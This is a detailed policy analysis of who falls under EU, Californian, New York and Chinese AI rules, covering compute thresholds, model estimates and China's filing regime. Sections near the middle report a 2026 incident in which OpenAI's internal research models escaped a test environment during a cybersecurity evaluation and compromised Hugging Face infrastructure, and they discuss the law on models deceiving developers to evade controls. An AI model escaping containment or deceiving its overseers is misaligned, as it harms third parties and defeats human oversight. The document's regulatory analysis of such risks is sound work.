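| Google | Indirect: its chips and the general trend | Yes | Signed in full |
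| Meta | Weak: its chips | Yes | Refused |

Meta's high revenue matters only if Meta has also trained, or is training, a frontier model. It probably has or is, given the chips it owns, but no public compute estimate confirms this.

The revenue test matters more for laboratories that have raised a lot of money and sell little, because money from investors is not revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. The company could have paid for about twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at about $140 million each.

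If it carried out even one, it would be a frontier developer under California's law, with only the lighter duties, and would not need a transparency report as long as it released nothing. In the EU, it would have no obligations for a model it used only for research.

California may change who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state faces as it implements the law. The National Law Review expects the definitions to expand and advises companies to keep checking their models and revenue against them.

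### Models kept in-house in California

Because California's definitions cover a model from the start of its training, a large frontier developer's framework must also address the risks of using frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends regular summaries of those risks to the state confidentially, so the public may never learn that the model exists. Illinois has followed California with its own law, which explicitly names development as a trigger, according to Huxiu.

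An incident in July 2026 tested how far the laws reach. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs the public model repository. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributes "the broadest confirmed role" to an "internal-only research model".

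If training that model took more than 10^26 operations, it was a frontier model in California even though OpenAI had not released it. But OpenAI may not have had to report the incident there, because SB 53 counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody must qualify on other grounds, for example that the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could also argue that the exception for tests designed to provoke such deception applies.

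OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training and development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, so the current definition applies until California changes it.

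### The EU dispute over OpenAI's research model

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, which left room for a dispute over the Hugging Face incident. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office's inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

The argument against coverage starts with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for those purposes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped.

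A Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The incident affected Hugging Face customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it is a weak reading of the Act. A model reaches the market when somebody supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face, and an escape does not count as supply even if it harms European customers.

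The Commission would have a better argument if OpenAI also used the model in its ordinary business. The law firm Weil reads the rules to mean that an internal model loses its exclusion if it is essential for providing a product or service. A model that only took tests would probably not be essential, but it might be if it also wrote code for ChatGPT or trained the models behind it. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house, and considers the question especially important when AI systems help to build their successors.

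Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out four readings of the Act under which it could cover internal deployment. On one of them, a developer puts an AI system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU. This would cover an internal tool that OpenAI staff use in Dublin, but it would be harder to apply to a test that took place entirely in the United States.

OpenAI may have had to report the incident even if the research model was outside the Act. If that model had the broadest role but not the only one, other models were presumably involved too. If any of those was already on the EU market as a model with systemic risk, OpenAI had to report a serious incident involving it. OpenAI did disclose the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones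 may not be. An incident involving only an unreleased research model would be the hardest to bring under the reporting duty.

The Commission could also have difficulty fining OpenAI for its conduct in the July incident, because it gained the power to impose fines only that August. It can still ask questions about the incident and act on any later breach. Euronews reported no finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the Act.

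## Mistral, Llama 3.1 and other models between the two compute thresholds

The EU presumes that a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP has systemic risk, while California and New York do not treat it as a frontier model. Most American developers with models in this range probably have larger ones too, so the states regulate those developers anyway. Mistral AI, a French company, has no known model above 10^26 FLOP, which makes it the clearest example of a developer that only the EU regulates.

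### Mistral Large and Large 2

Mistral released its first Large model in February 2024. Epoch AI used the known cost of training and the prices of the French cloud company Scaleway to estimate that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10 per cent above the EU threshold. If Mistral paid 10 per cent more for each chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would fall to the threshold, so it is not precise enough to show whether Large was above or below it.

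Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed at the time that Mistral had spent more than $10 million on the model. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

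Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on what it knew about Large, details of the training cluster and benchmark scores. That estimate may be too high. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, so the estimate implies about 28 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, which came out that summer. But Large 2 is probably still above the EU threshold, because it would have passed it with 13.6 trillion tokens.

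### Mistral's models of 2025 and 2026

For its newer models, Mistral publishes sizes and some hardware details but not the number of training tokens. The training summaries that the EU requires don't help much, because they give only a range. Mistral's *Ministral 3 8B* (2026), the summary for a much smaller model, gives the range as more than 10 trillion tokens.

**Large 3**, from December 2025, is a mixture of experts with 41 billion active parameters. It would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral used 28.5 to 45 trillion tokens, the range known for Chinese models of 2026, pre-training would have taken 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 14 weeks to reach the threshold. Large 3 is probably below the threshold, though post-training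 could push it over.

In its legal documentation, Mistral classes Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. This fits the estimate but is only weak evidence for it, because models with systemic risk are also general-purpose models.

**Medium 3.5**, from April 2026, has the same classification, which is more surprising because it probably took more compute than Large 3, despite its name. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that it is a dense model with 128 billion parameters, so training it on 13 trillion tokens would reach the EU threshold. If Mistral used as much data as Z.ai did for GLM-5, the total would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

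The deadline for Medium 3.5 is also open to dispute. Mistral lists the model as a version of Medium 3.0, which it released on 7 May 2025, before the EU's duties for new models began. That would give Mistral until August 2027 to comply, but only if both versions come from the same large pre-training run. Outsiders can't even check whether the two models have the same number of parameters, because Mistral has not published Medium 3.0's size.

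**Large 4**, nicknamed Le Chonk, matters most because it is the current flagship. It has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. One of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40 per cent utilisation

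3,800 × (60 × 86,400) × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

If the chips ran at the usual 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed, training Large 4 took 1.5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate may be a little high, since it implies 50 to 84 trillion training tokens, and none of the Chinese models is known to have used more than 45 trillion. With 45 trillion tokens, Large 4 would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the EU threshold. It falls below the threshold only if Mistral used fewer than 34 trillion tokens, which would mean the chips ran at no more than about 20 per cent of their peak speed.

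After the preview version, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning before publishing the weights at the end of October, and this compute counts too. The model is therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP, but the evidence falls short of the threefold margin needed for a conclusive hardware estimate.

The same figures show that the model is below the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at full 16-bit speed for two months without a pause, the total would be 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, which would raise that maximum to just under 10^26 FLOP, and real training runs fall well short of the maximum.

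If Large 4 did cross the EU threshold, Mistral has had to meet the systemic-risk duties since the preview opened on 6 October 2026. Mistral could try to rebut the presumption, but that would be awkward because its own publicity places Large 4 among the top five models in the world on an independent cybersecurity index. To support its case, Mistral could cite a blind comparison in which professional programmers preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

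### Why only the EU reaches Mistral

Mistral does not meet the American compute tests and would also fail California's revenue test for 2026, which uses 2025 revenue. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* cites a Financial Times report that annual sales had probably passed $100 million in 2025. Sharecast News' *Mistral invests in Swedish infrastructure as annual revenues top $400m* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Mistral's annualized revenue was more than $400 million, 20 times the figure a year earlier.

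If Mistral's revenue grew steadily between those two rates, it would have totaled roughly $130 million in 2025. Even at the February rate throughout 2025, it would have stayed below $500 million.

Mistral will probably soon pass the revenue test in California and New York. TelecomLive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026) reported from Davos that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected more than €1 billion ($1.2 billion) that year. If he was right, the company will pass the test from January 2027, and only the compute threshold will then exempt it from the duties of a large frontier developer.

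Mistral could cross the 10^26-operation threshold with its next model. The chips that trained Large 4 would need about ten months to reach 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, but four times as many would need only two and a half. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, partly to expand its training capacity, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. SB 53 would apply as soon as Mistral began a training run above the threshold. California could also enforce SB 53 against Mistral more easily than against a developer with no American presence, because Mistral has a Californian subsidiary, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*.

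China's rules probably do not reach Mistral either, because it has no known service for the mainland public.

Nvidia may also be regulated only in the EU, for a different reason. Its revenue is far above $500 million, but no public estimate puts any of its models above 10^26 FLOP.

### Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B

Meta and Nvidia published the figures for their largest open models of 2024, so the calculation is simple. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

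6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At full speed, the chips could perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations in those hours, so the total implies utilisation of about 35 per cent, which is plausible. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the EU threshold and 38 per cent of the state threshold.

Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens:

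6 × 340 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Nvidia intended the model mainly to generate synthetic data for training other models. The EU's rules still cover it because it is a general language model that anyone in Europe can download.

Both companies placed their models on the EU market in summer 2024 by publishing the weights. Neither model reaches California and New York's compute threshold, so the companies' high revenue doesn't affect how those states treat the models.

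Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would also have fallen between the two thresholds. Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the model was still in training. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 but did not release it with the rest of the Llama 4 family, so it did not come under the EU's rules when they did.

### Doubao-pro, GLM-4-Plus and Pangu Ultra

Three older Chinese models also have estimates above 10^25 FLOP, but it is doubtful whether their developers ever offered them in the EU.

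ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold Doubao-pro through its Chinese cloud service, Volcano Engine. Epoch AI estimates from the model's parameter count and training data that training it took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, clearly above the EU threshold. ByteDance did not publish the weights, and there is no public evidence that it marketed the model in Europe.

ByteDance has taken a different approach with a later model, Seed 2.0 Pro. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a catalogue by the Dublin research group AIAL, includes an EU training summary for the model. ByteDance would have little reason to publish one if it did not consider the model to be on the EU market.

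Z.ai released GLM-4-Plus in August 2024 through its API only. Its training compute is estimated at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate is based on benchmark scores and the true figure could be as low as 7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. An earlier version of GLM-4, from January 2024, has a better-supported estimate of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. GLM-4-Plus is probably above it too, but it was on the EU market only if Z.ai supplied it to customers there, which is not publicly known.

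Huawei described Pangu Ultra in April 2025 to show that it could train a large model on its own Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The model is dense, with 135 billion parameters, and Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 135 × 10^9 × 13.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

Pangu Ultra's estimated training compute is 7 per cent above the 10^25 threshold, before counting post-training. The formula slightly understates compute, so the model is probably above the threshold, but the Commission tolerates a 30 per cent error, so an honest estimate could still be below 10^25.

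Huawei offered Pangu Ultra to commercial customers but did not publish its weights. When it released the weights of some other Pangu models that summer, the licence prohibited their use in the European Union. Under the Commission's guidelines, an explicit exclusion like this keeps a developer from becoming a provider. Pangu Ultra was therefore probably never on the EU market, unless Huawei sold access to a European customer.

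AIAL's catalogue has no training summary from Huawei or Z.ai. Its absence proves little about Pangu Ultra and GLM-4-Plus, because providers have until 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

### Weaker models above the threshold and stronger ones below it

DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and is clearly below the EU threshold. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek tested both chat models under the same conditions:

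| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 23.3 | 39.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 24.5 | 42.0 |

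DeepSeek had an interest in the result, but differences of 16 or 17 points in mathematics and software are too large for a favourable test set-up to explain. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, so its developers also benefited from newer methods. The EU threshold does not adjust for this, so Llama 3.1 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and V3, the stronger model, is not.

Pangu Ultra is a similar case. Huawei described its results as competitive with those of DeepSeek-R1, but used more than two and a half times as much compute to train it. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the training of its base model, V3.

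The problem has not gone away with newer models. In October 2026, Mistral published comparisons that include both Kimi K3, which is almost certainly above the EU threshold, and an October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose pre-training took less than half of it. DeepSeek's model scored higher on all three tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 41% | 57% | 51% |
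| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 21% | 31% | 41% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code changes) | 17.3% | 19.3% | 19.7% |

Mistral competes with both companies, so it had no obvious reason to favour either. The cybersecurity result is the most relevant to systemic risk, and V4.1-Flash also beat Mistral's own model on that test. But K3 does better on broader tests, so these three results do not show that V4.1-Flash is stronger overall. DeepSeek may have added a good deal of reinforcement learning by October, but to cross the threshold it would have had to use more compute after pre-training than during it.

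According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the provider of a weak model above 10^25 FLOP can rebut its classification by arguing either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it poses no systemic risk despite having them. If a strong model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to notice the model and designate it to correct the classification.

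### The 2027 deadline and models already out of use

Llama 3.1, Nemotron-4, Mistral Large and Large 2 were all on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The same deadline would apply to the three Chinese models if their developers supplied them in the EU before 2 August 2025. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, providers of these older models can also leave gaps in the training summary if they explain that the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to obtain.

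By then hardly anyone will use them for demanding work. According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, Mistral was due to retire Large 2.1, the last version of Large 2, from its API on 31 May 2026, 14 months before the deadline. Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 will be three years old. Mistral's October comparisons include Meta's newer Muse Spark Open but no Llama model.

The published weights of Llama 3.1 405B remain available, though, so companies can keep building on the model. Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Meta remains responsible for the original and would have a strong case for a rebuttal in 2027, when the model will be far behind the frontier.

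Among the models considered here, the classification has immediate consequences only for Mistral's recent ones.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold | On the EU market? | When EU duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not settled | Yes | August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably above | Yes | August 2027 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, with assumed tokens | Probably below | Yes | Now |
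| Mistral Medium 3.5 | No figure; 10^25 at 13 trillion tokens | Probably above | Yes | August 2027 if a version of Medium 3.0, otherwise now |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.3 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Probably above | Yes | Now |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Clearly above | Yes | August 2027 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Clearly above | Yes | August 2027 |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Clearly above | No public evidence | August 2027, if on the market |
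| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Probably above | Unknown | August 2027, if on the market |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.07 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably not | August 2027, if on the market |

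## Services and models that only China's rules reach

China's test depends on who can use a service, so it covers many products whose models fall far below the European and American compute thresholds. It also leaves out the world's most capable models, because their developers don't offer them to the mainland public.

### How Doubao gets its filing

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Under China's rules, it counts as a service that can shape public opinion because it answers open-ended questions from anyone who signs up. It therefore needs a security assessment and a filing.

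The company that provides the service has to file through its local cyberspace authority, which for ByteDance is the Beijing office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The provider submits a security assessment, done either in-house or by an outside firm, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model for testing. The local office reviews the filing, and then the national Cyberspace Administration makes the final decision. ByteDance's model, then called Skylark, was in the first group to complete this process, in August 2023.

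The rules on synthetic content require the separate algorithm filing from both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies its technology, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey from the law firm Han Kun (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026). These can be different companies, but ByteDance fills both roles for Doubao.

Beijing now gives companies one-on-one guidance on filing, which has cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By late February 2026, companies in the city had filed 216 models, a little over a quarter of the national total.

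### What the assessment tests

Providers follow the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The T marks the standard as recommended, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted because officials review the company's assessment against it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two risks apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine, where answers must be accurate and reliable.

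The 2024 document turned these risks into tests with pass marks, and the national standard follows it closely:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
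| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by having its model refuse everything that sounds political.

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That tolerance may be sensible for rude or biased remarks, but it would be very loose for instructions that could help somebody build a weapon. The tests also measure only what the model says with its safeguards on, whereas most evaluations of catastrophic risk are designed to measure what it could do for a user who got around them.

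### Building on a filed model

If a travel company adds a chatbot to its app and uses Doubao's model through an API to write the answers, it doesn't have to repeat ByteDance's filing. It registers the application with its local cyberspace office. The company must also display the model's name and filing number, or its own registration number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

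The simpler procedure is for applications that directly use a filed model, through an API or in some other way. If the travel company instead fine-tuned an open model on its own data, nobody would have reviewed the resulting model, and the company would normally need a full filing. It is less clear which procedure applies if the company runs an unmodified copy of a filed open model on its own servers, because that could count as directly using the model "in some other way".

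Phone makers have gone through the full procedure even for services that use another company's model. 金融界's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) reports seven filings in July 2026 for services that run on the phone itself. One is from the phone maker nubia, so the filed service is nubia's own, but the filing's title includes the name Doubao and the model apparently comes from ByteDance.

A filing can also outlast the model that officials tested. Developers replace their models every few months, but the Cyberspace Administration announced only one change of filing details among more than 1,100 filed services in September and October 2026. Providers may report other updates without public notice, but the public record contains no evidence that a large improvement in a model's abilities leads to a new filing.

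### The newest count

The Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办) publishes totals of filed services and registered applications every two months. Its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of the end of October. ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) reports that more than 700 million people in China use generative AI.

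| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Sina's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) and the third from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations are growing faster. There were 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October, so more companies now build on a filed model than file their own.

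These are counts of services, and one company can have several. By public estimates, only about ten Chinese models are near or above the EU threshold, so nearly all of the 1,245 filed services must run on smaller models.

### Filed services on small models

The phone services are the clearest examples. A phone has to hold the whole model in memory along with everything else it runs, which in practice limits the model to a few billion parameters. The notices don't include model sizes or compute figures, but other information allows a rough estimate.

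**vivo's BlueLM** (蓝心 in Chinese) is among the seven services filed in July. The version that vivo presented for phones in 2024 has three billion parameters. Even if vivo had trained it on 45 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, the total would be

6 × 3 × 10^9 × 45 × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

which is 8 per cent of the EU threshold and less than 1 per cent of the state threshold.

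**Apple Intelligence**, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, is in the same group. Apple will reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba on the Chinese service (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026), but which models it will use is not public. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes a four-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, and training a model like that would have taken about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. After the filing, Apple still had to announce the launch date, the first features and the supported devices, as Sina noted in July. In November Apple also registered the service for tablets and computers (AppleInsider, *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China*, 2026).

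**Baichuan**, a Chinese start-up, was in the first group of filings in August 2023, alongside ByteDance. Its largest model at the time had 53 billion parameters. Baichuan did not publish how much data it trained this model on, but it used 2.6 trillion tokens for the smaller models it released the following month. Training the large model on the same amount of data would take 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

None of these models would be in the EU's systemic-risk tier unless the European Commission designated it, and none would be a frontier model in California or New York. A developer that offered one in the EU would probably have only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. In China, their providers need the same type of filing as ByteDance needs for Doubao, whose model probably took at least ten times as much compute.

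### GPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to the public in mainland China, so they have nothing to file there, even though their best models are ahead of every Chinese model. Chinese officials have no procedure for assessing a foreign model before its release elsewhere, and the Interim Measures don't require one.

Some people on the mainland reach these services through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. That probably does not make OpenAI a provider in China, since the company tries to keep such users out. A Chinese business that resells access, however, is itself offering a service to the mainland public. In 2024, for example, a local regulator in Chongqing penalised a company that had offered ChatGPT without an assessment or filing. Resellers can't use the simpler registration, because the model behind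 their service is not on the list of filed models.

Apple needs Chinese partners for the same reason. Outside mainland China, it connects Apple Intelligence to ChatGPT, but on the mainland that feature would offer the public a foreign model that has not been filed with Chinese regulators.

Claude may also have reached mainland users through DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic says passed their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Stan, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot within ten days, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the customers received Claude's answers, an unfiled foreign model was answering some of the Chinese public's requests under the name of a filed one. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to tell users which model they are using.

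### Chinese models in the laboratory, in companies and abroad

In China, a laboratory doesn't have to file a model that it uses only for research, even one trained with 10^27 operations, and a bank doesn't have to file one that it runs for its own staff. California's law, by contrast, covers frontier models even if their developers use them only internally.

A service for foreign users needs no filing either. China's filing duty doesn't apply to ByteDance's separate chatbot for other countries, called Cici and later Dola, as long as it stays off the mainland market. Other Chinese laws may still apply. Huxiu points out that a Chinese company hosting its model on European servers for European customers may need to check whether it needs an export licence or a security assessment for sending data abroad.

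Open weights are the most important case because Chinese developers reach most of their foreign users by publishing them. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou uploads a model to Hugging Face and offers no chatbot, app or API at home. It has published a file that other people can use to build a service, but on the natural reading it has not itself provided content to the mainland public. China also blocks Hugging Face, so people there can't easily download the file. Uploading it to a Chinese repository such as Alibaba's ModelScope would make it easier for them to get, but the start-up still wouldn't be running a service.

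An official could argue that the start-up supplies technology for other companies' services and therefore needs an algorithm filing. That argument is plausible once a Chinese company uses the weights in a public product, and weak before then. Either way, the company that offers the product would have to assess the service.

In the EU, the same upload is enough to make the start-up a provider. The developer of a large Chinese model who offers no public service in mainland China could therefore have safety duties under the EU's rules but none under China's. This does not apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all run public services on the mainland.

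| Case | Filing duty in China |
|---|---|
| Doubao, or DeepSeek's app | Full filing |
| Chatbot that only calls a filed model | Registration with the local office |
| AI features that run on a phone | Full filing, in the cases announced so far |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, not offered on the mainland | None |
| Chinese reseller of ChatGPT to the mainland public | Full filing |
| Chinese model used only in research or by a company's own staff | None |
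| Chinese chatbot offered only abroad | None, but export and data rules may apply |
| Open weights with no mainland service | Probably none until somebody builds a public service on them |

### How far Chinese rules cover catastrophic risks

The government built the filing system mainly to control content and protect public order, and for those purposes a small chatbot with millions of users matters more than a huge model in a laboratory. It would therefore be unfair to judge the system only by how well it finds dangerous frontier models. The system also lets officials examine a service before the public gets it and refuse to let it launch, which California's law does not.

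Chinese authorities can also act against services after launch. The first stage of a national campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm 植德律师事务所.

Chinese authorities have also addressed catastrophic risks, but mostly in non-binding documents. In the 2024 document, they told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and asked them to watch for uses in malware and in biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for these dangers, so a provider could meet every pass mark without examining them.

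The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, goes further by covering loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends countermeasures for developers and users, who face no penalty for ignoring them.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the closest Chinese counterpart to the frameworks of American developers. It sets "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that act as early warnings for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. No law requires developers to adopt it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary commitments to test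 their models for safety.

China's binding law is more general. The Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since January 2026. The article calls for better monitoring and assessment of risks and stronger safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for later rules, but does not specify which dangerous capabilities developers should test for or what result would be unacceptable.

### Companion services and the inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

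New rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026. They require security measures throughout a service's life, including deployment, upgrades and closure, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Providers may not give records of users' interactions to third parties. One such service completed its filing in September or October. Coverage again depends on how people use the service, so the rules cover a small model that acts as a friend but not a far more capable one that only writes software.

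The Cyberspace Administration's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot is about user data as well. Officials have questioned staff at both companies, Stan reports, and the administration can order products off the market without going to court. The inquiry does not focus on Alibaba, even though Anthropic attributes by far the most exchanges with Claude to it, which suggests that the regulator's main concern is not the abilities Chinese models gained from Claude. The inquiry could lead to stricter controls on where companies send their customers' requests, but nothing reported about it points to a compute or capability test.

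### The planned AI law

China has no general statute on AI, and most of its current rules come from ministries. An AI law could add a compute or capability threshold, but the government has not announced one. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, called for faster work on a law in July 2026. It repeated the call in November and added that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng (November 2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out.

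In 2024, however, a group of Chinese legal scholars published their own draft of an AI law, with extra duties for "critical AI". This category included foundation models above a level of computing power, parameters or use that the authorities would set. The draft has no official status. If legislators adopted something similar, a model could come under stricter duties because of its size even if the public couldn't use it, which would bring China's rules closer to those of the EU, California and New York.

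### Possible limits on access from abroad

According to Huxiu, China is also considering restrictions on the export of its frontier models. Officials could decide which models to cover by training compute or benchmark results, but they could also name particular companies or require a licence for each release. China set no numerical threshold in 2020 when it added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its list of technologies that need permission for export, a change that affected the sale of TikTok.

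An export limit could become the first Chinese rule to single out the most capable models. It would be meant to keep a strategic asset in China, and a model without an export licence could still be offered to the mainland public after the ordinary filing.

The effects would be larger in Europe. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software. Other European companies have chosen Chinese open weights partly because no foreign government can switch them off. That would still be true of weights the companies have already downloaded, but they might not get the next version. Huxiu thinks Chinese developers could hasten the restrictions by promoting their open models more actively in Europe.

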